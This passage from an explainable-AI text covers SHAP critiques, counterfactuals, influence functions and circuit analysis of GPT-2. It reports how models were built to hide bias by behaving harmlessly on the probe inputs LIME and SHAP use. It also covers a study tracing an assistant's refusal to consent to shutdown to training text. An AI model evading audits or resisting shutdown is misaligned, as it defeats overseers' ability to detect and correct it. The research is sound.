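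*Explainability is Not a Game* examines every non-constant yes/no function of four yes/no inputs. In more than 99% of them, an irrelevant input gets a non-zero score in at least one case. A tiny score need not mislead anyone, but it is more worrying when an irrelevant input gets a larger score, ignoring sign, than a relevant one. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) looks for this in two published decision trees, using exact Shapley values. This happens for 151 of the 768 possible patients in a tree for diagnosing meningitis, and for 82 of the 486 possible fruits in a tree for judging ripeness. For one patient, the absence of petechiae (small spots from bleeding under the skin) scored −0.14 although it could not affect the result, while vomiting and place of residence, which could, scored 0.04 each.

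Defenders of SHAP reply that the score has a different purpose, which is to measure how the applicant's answers account for the difference between the model's output and the average output. A clean record raises the average from 3/8 to 3/4. The uninformativeness axiom does not support the critics, since it requires a score of zero only for an input that changes nobody's output, and the record determines the output for anyone with a steady income.

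Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate the reply and reject it, because people read the scores as measures of importance to the individual prediction. The mathematics of SHAP is sound, but a refused applicant rarely asks why the result differs from the average over all possible applicants. A letter that ranked the three inputs by score without mentioning the average would be easy to misread.

*Explainability is Not a Game* gives a more startling example, in which a college uses a model to predict how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. The model predicts one activity for every honours student and some other number for everyone else, so for an honours student only honours status matters. Yet her honours status gets a score of zero. The model predicts four or seven activities for arts students without honours and none for other students without honours, so honours status lowers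 the prediction in some comparisons and raises it in others, and the effects cancel. Part of the problem is how the output is coded, because honours status gets the entire score if the output is instead 1 for "one activity" and 0 for any other number. Recoding doesn't help in the case of the refused applicant, where the output is already 0 or 1.

The critics have since tried to repair SHAP. *The Explanation Game* (2025) proposes a corrected score that keeps Shapley's formula, and Marques-Silva discussed such corrections in a July 2026 talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. One possible repair sets v(S) to 1 if fixing the inputs in S guarantees the refusal and to 0 otherwise. The clean record then scores 0, and the other two inputs score 1/2 each. However, computing v now requires a proof for each set, which brings the same computational difficulties as finding sufficient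 reasons.

### Compared with whom

A cheaper option is to change the background. The refused applicant's SHAP values vary with it as follows.

| Background | Clean record | No steady income | Short stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight combinations | +5/24 | −7/24 | −7/24 |
| The three approved combinations | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| "No" to all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing the applicant with approved applicants seems closest to what they want to know. But the record drops out of the explanation only because everyone who was approved has a clean one, and with a more complicated model it might not drop out. Huang and Marques-Silva report that the problems became more frequent in their first experiments with baselines.

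Filling in inputs independently also creates people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of employment. The model's outputs for them count towards everyone's scores. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* warns of the same problem in models of physical systems, where most such combinations are states the system never reaches.

Some versions of SHAP avoid this by filling in the unknown inputs only from people who share the known ones. As a result, they can give credit to an input the model doesn't use. Suppose a model uses only income, and applicants have a steady income exactly when they have a long stay. For an approved applicant, the ordinary version assigns +1/2 to income and 0 to length of stay, while the alternative assigns +1/4 to each. The ordinary version correctly shows which input the model uses, while the alternative reflects the fact that either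 input is enough to predict the result. An auditor checking whether a lender uses a forbidden input therefore needs the ordinary version, but one looking for stand-ins for that input may prefer the alternative.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* similarly objects that popular methods, including SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients, assign importance to inputs that have no statistical association with the target. For example, a lender might record last year's total pay and, separately, the bonuses included in it. If only regular pay is related to repayment, a good model subtracts the bonus from the total, so the bonus gets a negative weight. This attribution is faithful to the model, which does use the bonus, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that people who receive bonuses repay less often.

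### Scores that do not track the model

A lender could exploit the artificial applicants to hide a biased model. In 2020 Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built models that followed a biased rule for realistic inputs and a harmless rule for inputs that looked like the artificial ones LIME and SHAP generate. Because both methods rely mostly on these artificial inputs, their scores reflected the harmless rule while the models still made biased decisions about real people. An auditor could uncover the bias by running the model on real applications from both groups, but not by reading the lender's explanations.

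Some attributions depend little on what the model has learned, even when nobody is trying to deceive. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests for heatmaps. In the first, they replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise its examples. A heatmap that explains what a network has learned should change in both tests. Plain gradients passed. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant that produces sharper pictures, hardly changed and still outlined the object in the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues observed that a simple edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces similar outlines. The heatmaps looked convincing because they resembled the photograph. Passing the tests is only weak evidence that a heatmap explains the model, since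 it shows only that the heatmap depends on the weights in some way.

### Different methods, different runs

Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues applied six attribution methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, to models for tables, text and images. The methods often disagreed about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Of 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had encountered such disagreements in their own work, and practitioners tended to resolve them by choosing a favourite method or using some other rule of thumb.

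Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, since a slope and a departure from the average are different quantities. Inconsistent results from a single method are harder to excuse. Hwang and colleagues kept the model and the applicant fixed and ran SHAP five times, each time drawing a new background of 100 people, the sample size common in SHAP's tutorials. In one case from a German credit dataset, the first run attributed a refusal to the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. A second run attributed it to savings, the checking account and credit history. The model had predicted the refusal with high confidence.

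The instability also appeared in less extreme cases. On a larger credit dataset with ten inputs and 45,000 people, two runs on the same person gave different leading features 42.9% of the time for one type of neural network. An improved way of choosing the background reduced this to 32.0%. Explanations of the same type of network were much more stable on the German credit data and on a diabetes dataset, where the leading feature stayed the same in about 96–97% of runs.

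The scores themselves barely changed. When several inputs have nearly equal scores, a tiny change reorders them, and a ranked list doesn't show how close they were. An American lender that took its principal reasons for a refusal from a single run might therefore give different reasons for the same decision after another run. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the spread over several runs. This is slow, since a single run over 9,000 people took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

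Fixing the background removes the variation between runs, but the choice of background is still arbitrary. When Hwang and colleagues summarised the background as a few typical people, repeated runs mostly agreed. However, in 78% to 90% of comparisons on the larger credit dataset, the top three features differed substantially from those obtained with the full training data.

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rates SHAP well above LIME on a scale of one to five. SHAP gets 4 for stability and LIME gets 1. For naming only features that influence the outcome, SHAP gets 5 and LIME gets 2. The 5 applies only to exact Shapley values, which a lender with a large neural network won't have. Even an exact value is a score for the refused applicant's record, so the 5 seems generous if "the outcome" means the decision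 about that person.

Retraining the model adds another source of variation. *Signal or noise?* repeatedly trained networks on the same data to classify electrocardiograms, changing only the random starting point. All were accurate, but their heatmaps had an average correlation of 0.52. The paper describes this as a conflict with implementation invariance, which seems too strong. That axiom applies only to networks that give the same output for every input, and equally accurate networks can differ on many inputs. Still, a doctor hoping to learn which part of a heartbeat indicates a disease would get a different answer from each network.

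When two inputs, such as income and savings, carry nearly the same information, retraining may produce one model that relies on income and another that relies on savings. A ranking that is faithful to both models must then order the two inputs differently for each. To stay the same, the ranking must either be wrong about one of the models or leave the inputs unordered. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete in this situation. Leaving the inputs unordered is probably the honest choice for a lender.

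### The same score for opposite behaviour

People who receive a score often want to know what would happen if they changed the input. Suppose loan requests are spread evenly between €0 and €10,000, and one applicant asks for €5,000. Lender A's score rises from 0 to 10 as the amount requested increases, by one point per €1,000, while lender B's falls from 10 to 0 at the same rate. Both give this applicant 5 points, which is also the average score, so the SHAP value of the loan amount is zero in both cases. But asking for €1,000 less would lower the applicant's score at lender A and raise it at lender B.

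Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general result of this kind. It makes two main assumptions:

- The method is complete and linear. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference from the baseline, and linearity means that adding models adds their attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify.
- The class of possible models is moderately rich. It must contain functions that can behave in any chosen way near the input and make up for it elsewhere, as neural networks with continuous inputs can.

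Someone might use the attributions to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near an input, for example whether or not a smaller loan would raise the score. This method cannot guarantee a better chance of being right than a coin toss both when the first hypothesis is true and when the second is true.

The theorem concerns the worst case over a class of models, so it does not show that every SHAP value from every trained network is useless. It does not apply to the running example, whose three yes/no inputs have no intermediate values where the function could change slope. It also does not cover plain gradients, which are not complete. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion by examining when three intuitive readings of SHAP values are valid. Two are valid only if the model is additive, meaning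 that each input contributes separately, and the third is valid only if the model's output is stable near the input.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task, then evaluating the model repeatedly, which can work better than more complex attribution methods. For the loan applicant, this means running the model with €4,000 instead of €5,000.

### Attribution for language models

For a language model, the features are usually tokens, the words or pieces of words in its input, and the output is the probability of a particular reply. A token can't be changed slightly, so gradient methods work on the list of numbers that represents it inside the model and combine the results into one score for the token. LIME and SHAP delete or mask tokens instead. The baseline is harder to justify than in lending, because a sentence with half its words missing is not an average sentence, and the model's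 output may change because the sentence is malformed rather than because information is missing.

Words also interact strongly. Suppose a model rates the sentiment of a review at 0 for an empty text, −0.2 for "not", −1.0 for "bad" and +0.6 for "not bad". Adding "not" changes the score by −0.2 when the text is empty and by +1.6 when it is "bad", so its Shapley value is the mean, +0.7. Adding "bad" changes the score by −1.0 when the text is empty and by +0.8 when it is "not", so its Shapley value is −0.1. The two values add up to the score for "not bad", +0.6, but a reader can't tell from them that "not" reverses the meaning of "bad".

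Researchers have responded by scoring larger pieces of text, or combinations of pieces. ContextCite, which Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, deletes random sentences from the documents a model was given, measures how the probability of the model's original reply changes, and fits a weighted sum that uses only a few sentences. It is essentially LIME with sentences as features, and it suits a reader who wants to know which source a statement depends on. SPEX, which Justin Kang and colleagues introduced in 2025, looks for groups of inputs that matter jointly. Earlier methods for finding such groups could handle about 20 inputs. SPEX can handle about 1,000 because it assumes that only a few groups have much effect.

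Feature attribution is also harder when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because that reasoning becomes part of its input. A method that explains the final answer may give most of the credit to the last few sentences the model wrote. Finding out which part of the original question mattered then requires attributing those sentences to earlier ones, and any errors carry back through every step.

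## Explanation by training examples and counterfactual cases

An attribution gives the refused applicant a score for each answer. A lender can instead point to particular cases, such as past borrowers whose data shaped the model, past borrowers whom the applicant resembles, or an imaginary applicant who differs slightly from the real one and gets the loan. A case is usually easier to follow than a list of scores, but what it leaves out is harder to identify.

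### Which borrowers shaped the model

The most direct way to find out what a training example contributed is to remove it and retrain the model. This is easy with the toy lender, which can leave out one past borrower at a time, go through the others in the order of the original table, and correct the weights as before.

| Borrower removed | Weights for record, income and stay | Applicant's score |
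|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.6, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.6 |
| "Yes" to all three, repaid | 1.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Clean record and steady income only, repaid | 1.3, 0.6, 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Clean record and long stay only, repaid | 1.3, 1.3, 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Any one of the five who defaulted | 1.6, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.6 |

Approval requires more than 2.5, so the applicant would still have been refused if any one borrower had been removed from the training data. Removing a defaulter changes nothing, because the model refused all five defaulters from the start and never needed correcting on them. One of the five is the only past borrower with the same three answers as the applicant. If that borrower had repaid, training would have produced weights of 2.6, 0.9 and 0.9, and the model would have approved the applicant. Which borrower was responsible for the refusal therefore depends on which change to the data we consider.

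Retraining once per example is far too slow for a large model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics that estimates what would happen if one training example z counted for slightly more:

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Here θ̂ stands for the trained parameters, z_test is the case to explain, and L is the loss, which measures the model's error on a case. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient ∇L(z, θ̂) gives the direction in which the example pushes the parameters. The Hessian H contains the second derivatives of the average loss, and its inverse accounts for how strongly the rest of the data resist that push. The remaining gradient converts the resulting shift in the parameters into a change in the loss on z_test. Removing z from a training set of n examples changes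 that loss by about −I/n.

Koh and Liang showed that calculating how much each training example influenced a prediction can help a developer find what to fix. They used a model that predicts whether diabetic patients will return to hospital. The training data originally included 24 children under ten. They removed 20 who had not returned, which left three who had and one who had not, and the model then misjudged many other children. Its coefficients did not reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 inputs had larger coefficients than the one for being a child. But when they calculated influences for one misjudged child, the four remaining children each had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient.

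Measuring the influence of training examples can also reveal differences between models that make the same prediction. Koh and Liang compared two classifiers that both correctly recognised a clownfish in a photograph. For the simpler classifier, the influential training images were those with the most similar pixels. For the deep network, they included other clownfish and some images of dogs that had helped it recognise the fish.

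### Estimates that differ from retraining

The formula assumes that training has found the single best setting of the parameters. Neural networks usually have many equally good settings, and developers often stop training early. The formula fails for the toy lender. Once training ends, the model makes no errors, and a small change to the weights doesn't introduce any. Every gradient is zero, and so is the Hessian, so it has no inverse. The usual remedy, called damping, is to add a small constant to the Hessian. With damping, the formula gives all eight borrowers an influence of zero, even though removing one of them lowers the applicant's score from 1.6 to 1.3.

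Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between the estimated and actual effects of removing a training example in a network with 2,616 parameters. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) reports much worse results for larger networks. Widening a small network from 8 to 50 units lowered the rank correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. For a network trained on the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet, the correlation was below 0.15 for both test images. The retraining was partly to blame, because two more passes through the complete data changed the loss on one test image by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing a single photograph.

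Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced most of the gap between influence estimates and the results of retraining to three differences. Retraining starts from scratch, while the influence formula starts from the finished model. Damping in the formula keeps the parameters close to where they were. And if the original training stopped early, retraining to the end adds further learning unrelated to the missing example. They conclude that influence functions give "accurate answers to a different question", because they found that the estimates closely match the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's predictions near their present values.

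This defence works for some uses, such as finding mislabelled examples. It works less well for someone who wants to know how a model came to refuse people like them, because that question is about the training that actually took place.

### Tracing a language model's output to its training text

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied a faster approximation of influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. One output they studied was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the reply but were about unrelated subjects. For the largest model, the most influential passages included a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with a crew to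 stay, and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

Larger models generally drew on passages related by theme rather than wording. Influence was spread over many passages, which suggests that the models were not simply reproducing a few of them. The models were also surprisingly sensitive to word order, since a passage had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply.

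Grosse and colleagues infer that role-playing of this kind results from imitation rather than sophisticated planning. Their evidence supports the role of imitation better than it rules out planning. It suggests that stories about reluctant machines made the reply more likely, but it doesn't show how the network produces the reply from the prompt. A network that had memorised fragments of dialogue and one that had learned a general notion of self-preservation might both have the Hal scene at the top of the list. Grosse and colleagues also expect their method to miss the formation of complex circuits during training. They searched only part of the training text and left out the later fine-tuning that had turned the model into an assistant.

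Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), however, report in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. One reason they give is that a change in a model's parameters does not always bring a corresponding change in its behaviour, a problem that would remain even if influence were computed exactly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also describes the original influence-function formula as performing poorly in practice.

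*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two main ways researchers test attribution methods. One is to retrain models on random subsets of the training data and check whether the method predicted the results. The other is to check whether the method ranks examples known to support an output above the rest.

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculate the influence of training examples exactly by differentiating through every step of training. When they removed a random 1% of an image classifier's training data and retrained it, their predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual results, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For a language model with about two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. To achieve this, they fixed the model's random starting point and the order of the data, so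 their predictions concern one particular model.

Most other methods describe what a training procedure does on average. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that, since the same data can produce different models, attribution should predict how an example changes the whole range of likely results. Chance can greatly affect an individual example's influence. In an experiment in *f-INE* (2025), an example had a high influence score when it appeared early in training and a much lower one when it appeared later. A person refused by a particular model seems to need an explanation of that model, but a regulator deciding whether a dataset is fit for use would want the average across training runs.

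The results are more mixed when researchers look for known supporting examples. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences that showed a particular point of grammar or fact. They kept the cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right, and checked whether influence functions could find the removed sentences. For phrases like "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences showed the right construction. For reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, although a simple keyword search found the reflexive sentences perfectly. Many of the other influential sentences were indirectly relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee".

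Facts were harder to trace to training sentences. In the model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the most influential sentences for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" mentioned both Paris and France, while 66% mentioned only one of them. The method might have failed, or small models might learn facts this way. Removing the sentences about a fact often did not make the model forget it, so some of the model's knowledge of the fact must have come from elsewhere.

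*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that influence estimates can only weakly match the effect of deleting or reweighting the examples. Different methods can also pick out different examples, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people could choose whichever method supports their claim. People would be tempted to do this in a dispute over who should be paid for training data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) holds that explanation is the distinctive use of these methods, since simpler methods can often select good data without showing why it helps. Explanation is a fair description of their purpose, but so far only the methods that need a lot of compute come close to achieving it.

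### Resemblance to stored cases

Some models decide by comparing each new case with stored ones, so a similar case is part of how they work. A simple lending model would find the past borrowers most like the applicant and copy the majority outcome. Suppose no borrower in the data matches the applicant exactly, but three differ in a single answer. Two of them repaid, and the third, who lacked a clean record, defaulted. If all answers count equally, the three are equally close, and the applicant gets the loan because most of them repaid. If the record counts for less than the other answers, the defaulter is the closest match and the lender refuses.

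A lender might explain a refusal by telling the applicant, "You resemble this borrower, who defaulted." That could be true, but the refusal would also depend on how the lender measures resemblance, which the explanation leaves out.

In 2019 Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues built a network of this kind, ProtoPNet, to identify birds. It learns a set of prototypes, each of which corresponds to a small patch of a training photograph. It then scores how closely parts of a new photograph match each prototype and adds up the weighted scores. A user can see, for instance, that the network matched the bird's wing to a wing in a training photograph. The network uses these scores to identify the bird, so the explanation is not post hoc.

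A prototype network compares image patches by their internal representations, which may not match what people see. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that changes to an image too small to notice could make a prototype match a different part of a bird. Image compression that people barely notice could also alter the similarity scores. In the same year, Meike Nauta and colleagues noted that a pair of matching patches does not show whether colour, texture or shape produced the match. When Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked people in 2022 to rate how similar such patches looked, their ratings often disagreed with the network's.

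A prototype can be faithful to the model and still mislead when the model calculates similarity differently from how the reader judges it. With loan data, the lender can fix this by listing the answers that matched and how much each one counted. With photographs, someone has to test which properties the network responds to, as Nauta and colleagues did by altering them one at a time.

### The nearest applicant who gets the loan

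Counterfactual explanations describe a case that need not exist. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define one as a statement that the model gave a certain score because some variables had certain values, and would have given another score if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without describing the inside of the model. The EU's Court of Justice later suggested that this form of explanation could be sufficient for some decisions.

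To find a counterfactual, a program keeps the model f fixed and searches for a new input x′:

arg min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises outputs that miss the desired result y′, and the second penalises distance from the actual input x. In practice, the program keeps increasing λ until the output is close enough to y′.

In the running example, let approval be 1 and refusal 0, and let d count the changed answers. Leaving the applicant's answers alone gives a loss of λ, because the output is wrong by 1. Adding either a steady income or a long stay gives a loss of 1, and adding both gives 2. Once λ is greater than 1, the two single changes tie for the lowest loss. The applicant would therefore have got the loan with a steady income alone or with a long stay alone. A solver finds the same two changes as contrastive explanations.

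A search that treats yes/no answers as ordinary numbers can return impossible values. With the toy lender's score and squared differences as the distance, the nearest approved applicant has a record of about 1.32, an income of 0.20 and a stay of 0.20. Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with a network that predicts law students' grades, where the search returned fractional and negative values for race. They solved it by running the search once for each permitted value and keeping the closest result.

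### Choosing among true answers

Buijsman notes that which input counts as nearest depends on the chosen measure of distance. For example, Wachter and colleagues used three different distances to search for the input nearest to one student's for which the law-school network predicted an average grade.

| Distance | Earlier grade average | Entrance exam score |
|---|---|---|
| None (actual values) | 2.7 | 18.3 |
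| Squared differences | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, adjusted for spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences, adjusted for spread | 2.7 | 34.9 |

Grade averages vary much less than exam scores, so plain squared differences make a large change in the average look small. Wachter and colleagues prefer a distance that divides each change by the input's median absolute deviation (its typical distance from the median), which tends to produce counterfactuals that change few inputs. But if more than half of applicants have a clean record, the median absolute deviation for that input is zero and the formula divides by zero. Somebody then has to decide how much a clean record counts compared with a steady income.

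Even when the distance measure is agreed, there can be many nearest cases. If a lender uses thirty yes/no inputs and approves anyone with at least fifteen "yes" answers, an applicant with thirteen could qualify by changing any two of their seventeen "no" answers. That makes 136 equally small changes. Each gives a true explanation, but a letter to the applicant has room for perhaps three.

Wachter and colleagues sensibly recommend giving several different counterfactuals rather than only the closest, and considering what the person can change. But the lender still chooses which to give, and its interests may differ from the applicant's. It might mention an input that sounds reasonable and leave out an embarrassing one. For the two black students among the law-school examples, the nearest counterfactuals changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.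 The same network's counterfactuals for the white students did not mention race. A counterfactual can therefore be evidence that a model uses a protected characteristic, but a counterfactual that doesn't mention the characteristic is not evidence that the model ignores it.

### Changing an input and changing a life

A correct counterfactual can still be bad advice, because one change in a person's life can lead to others. If the refused applicant has no steady income while waiting to build up a long stay, they may miss payments, lose their clean record and be refused again.

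Advice can also set the target too high. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income plus twice their savings is at least €60,000. An applicant who earns €30,000 and has €10,000 in savings reaches €50,000 under this formula. If their savings stay the same, they need to earn €40,000. But if they save half of any rise in income, €35,000 is enough, because their savings will grow to €12,500.

Wachter and colleagues knew that their method treats inputs as independent, and gave two reasons for keeping it that way. An accurate causal model is very hard to build and to explain to a layperson. Treating inputs as independent also makes sense when someone is checking for errors in their data. If the lender recorded "no steady income" by mistake, correcting the entry changes nothing else in the file, and the counterfactual correctly predicts the result. This justifies the method for people who want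 to contest a decision, but not for those who want advice.

Research on recourse, a person's ability to obtain a better decision by changing their own situation, aims to fill this gap. In 2019 Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu developed a method for models that add up weighted inputs. It searches only for changes a person could make, which excludes becoming younger. It can also prove that no such change would lead to approval, which an auditor may find more useful than any single piece of advice.

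Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera searched for the action requiring the least effort rather than the nearest input, using a causal model to work out what else the action would change. This would give the right advice to the applicant with savings if the causal model was correct. They also proved that nobody can guarantee recourse without knowing the exact equations that connect the inputs. They therefore proposed seeking actions that are likely to succeed given what is known, which seems the most that a lender can honestly offer.

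The model may also change before the applicant reapplies. If the toy lender retrains without the past borrower who had only a clean record and a steady income, the weights become 1.3, 0.6 and 1.3. An applicant who followed the advice and found a steady income would now score 1.9 and be refused. Sohini Upadhyay, Shalmali Joshi and Himabindu Lakkaraju proposed in 2021 searching for changes that would still work if the model shifted modestly, though these changes usually require more of the applicant. A lender could also promise to honour its advice for a year, even if the model changes.

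## Explanation by internal mechanism

The refused applicant can learn from a counterfactual what would have changed the output, but not how the model got from the three answers to the refusal. A mechanistic explanation fills that gap with a claim about which parts of the model produced the behaviour and what role each part played. Nobody assigned roles to the parts of a large network, so researchers have to discover those roles by experiment. They have a great advantage over neuroscientists because they can record and change almost anything inside an artificial network, limited mainly by computing power, as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*.

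### Features and circuits

When a network processes an input, each of its units produces a number called an activation. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define a feature as an interpretable property that the network encodes in its activations, such as the presence of a curve in a photograph. A circuit is a set of features that are linked by weights and together perform a task.

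Many units respond to several unrelated things instead of encoding a single feature, which researchers call polysemanticity. Researchers therefore usually look for features as directions, which are weighted combinations of many activations. In a lender's network, for example, neither of two units might track steady income on its own, while 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the second tracks it well.

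Researchers who already have a property in mind can find its direction by training a probe, a small model that predicts the property from the activations. To find features nobody has thought of, they often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each pattern of activations from a few of them. They then label each direction by looking at the inputs that activate it. The settings they choose affect how finely the autoencoder divides up the activations, so one run might find a single feature where another finds several.

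### From information to mechanism

Finding a feature shows only that the information is present. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out what else researchers must establish before calling something a mechanism.

An explanation by internal mechanism has to show that the network uses the information found in its activations. Suppose a probe can recover applicants' sex from the activations of a lender's network. The later layers might rely on this information, or it might be an unused by-product of other inputs. The difference would matter to an auditor. To find out, researchers remove or alter the information and see whether the output changes.

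Even if disabling a part changes the output, the experiment doesn't reveal what the part does. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one song region of a finch's brain disrupts its singing at once, but the bird soon recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions that could produce song without it. Networks can also compensate when researchers disable a part. A researcher should therefore state which operation the part performs and predict which later quantities will change and which will not.

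The next step is to work out how the parts depend on each other, and the last is to check whether the account holds elsewhere, for example in a network trained from a different random starting point. Hu and colleagues report that a circuit's algorithm can stay fairly constant across training and model sizes while the components that implement it change. The right level for an explanation may therefore be higher than the level at which researchers made the original finding.

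### How GPT-2 chooses a name

The best-known worked example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). It studies GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The model has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads. An attention head moves information from earlier words to later positions, and is said to "attend" most to the words it takes the most information from.

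The measure was the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", which averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. The model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time, but gave it an average probability of only 49%, since other words could also come next. The explanation is therefore contrastive. It covers why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", but not why it would produce a name at all. The choice of measure matters, because *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80% for the same model on this task.

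Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a method called path patching:

1. Run the model on the original sentence, and again on a version with three unrelated names.
2. Rerun the original, but replace what one head sends along a chosen route with what it sent in the second run.
3. Measure how far the difference between the two names' scores falls.

A large fall means that the head sends something important along that route.

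Three heads in the late layers had a large direct effect. On average they gave 59% of their attention to the correct name, which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these three heads name movers.

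Path patching traced the name movers' attention to Mary rather than John to four earlier heads, which steer attention away from John. Those four depend on other heads that detect that "John" has already appeared and pass on its earlier position. The full circuit, which has 26 heads in seven groups, finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the one that remains.

Two of the groups were unexpected. One contains heads that lower the score of the correct name, possibly to limit the penalty during training when the model is wrong. The researchers found the other when they disabled all three name movers and the circuit's performance dropped by only 5%, because other heads had started copying the name instead. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

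### Three tests of a circuit

Wang and colleagues then tested their circuit in three ways. In each test they disabled heads by replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences with unrelated names. Let F be the average difference between the two names' scores, M the whole model and C the circuit.

Faithfulness requires the circuit's performance, F(C), to be close to the full model's performance, F(M). With every head outside the circuit disabled, the two differed by 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

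A faithful circuit can leave out part of the mechanism if the network has more than one circuit for the same task. Suppose a lender's network contains two separate circuits that each apply the lender's rule, and it approves an applicant if either circuit does. Either circuit alone would reproduce every decision, but an engineer who disabled one, thinking it was the whole mechanism, would find the decisions unchanged. Completeness requires the circuit and the model to behave similarly when researchers disable the same heads in both. Formally, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit.

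There are too many sets to test them all. The GPT-2 circuit did well when the researchers removed random sets or whole groups, but when they searched for the worst sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original score difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete, and nobody had a clear interpretation of the sets that exposed this.

Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make that head's contribution visible. Every head passed, though removing some of them changed the result by only about 1% of the original score difference.

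A smaller circuit, which left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the correct answer's score, came within 0.1 of the full model, while the larger circuit came within only 0.46. But it was much easier to show that the smaller circuit was incomplete. An explanation can therefore be more faithful than another by this measure and still be worse.

The account also leaves out much of GPT-2, including the layers between its attention layers, which process each position separately. When the researchers disabled all of these layers except the first, the model could no longer do the task, but they did not work out what the layers contribute.

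The best evidence for the circuit may be a prediction based on it. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, then repeating "Mary", the correct answer, should confuse it too. When the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Mentioning John again instead had no such effect. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what happens inside the model when it reads them.

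### Matching a network to an algorithm

"Find the names, discard the repeated one" is an algorithm, and causal abstraction gives an exact meaning to the claim that a network carries one out. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as the theoretical foundation for this kind of research. Roughly, an algorithm explains a network if matching interventions on both give matching results. Geiger and colleagues write the condition as

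τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The map ω translates that intervention into one on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's resulting state into a state of the algorithm. The equation has to hold for every intervention that ω covers.

Suppose, for example, that the toy lender's program first adds the weights for income and length of stay, and then adds the weight for the record. The proposed algorithm checks whether the applicant has a steady income or a long stay and, if so, approves the applicant if the record is clean. The claim is that the program's subtotal corresponds to the result of that first check, with 0 meaning "no" and anything higher meaning "yes".

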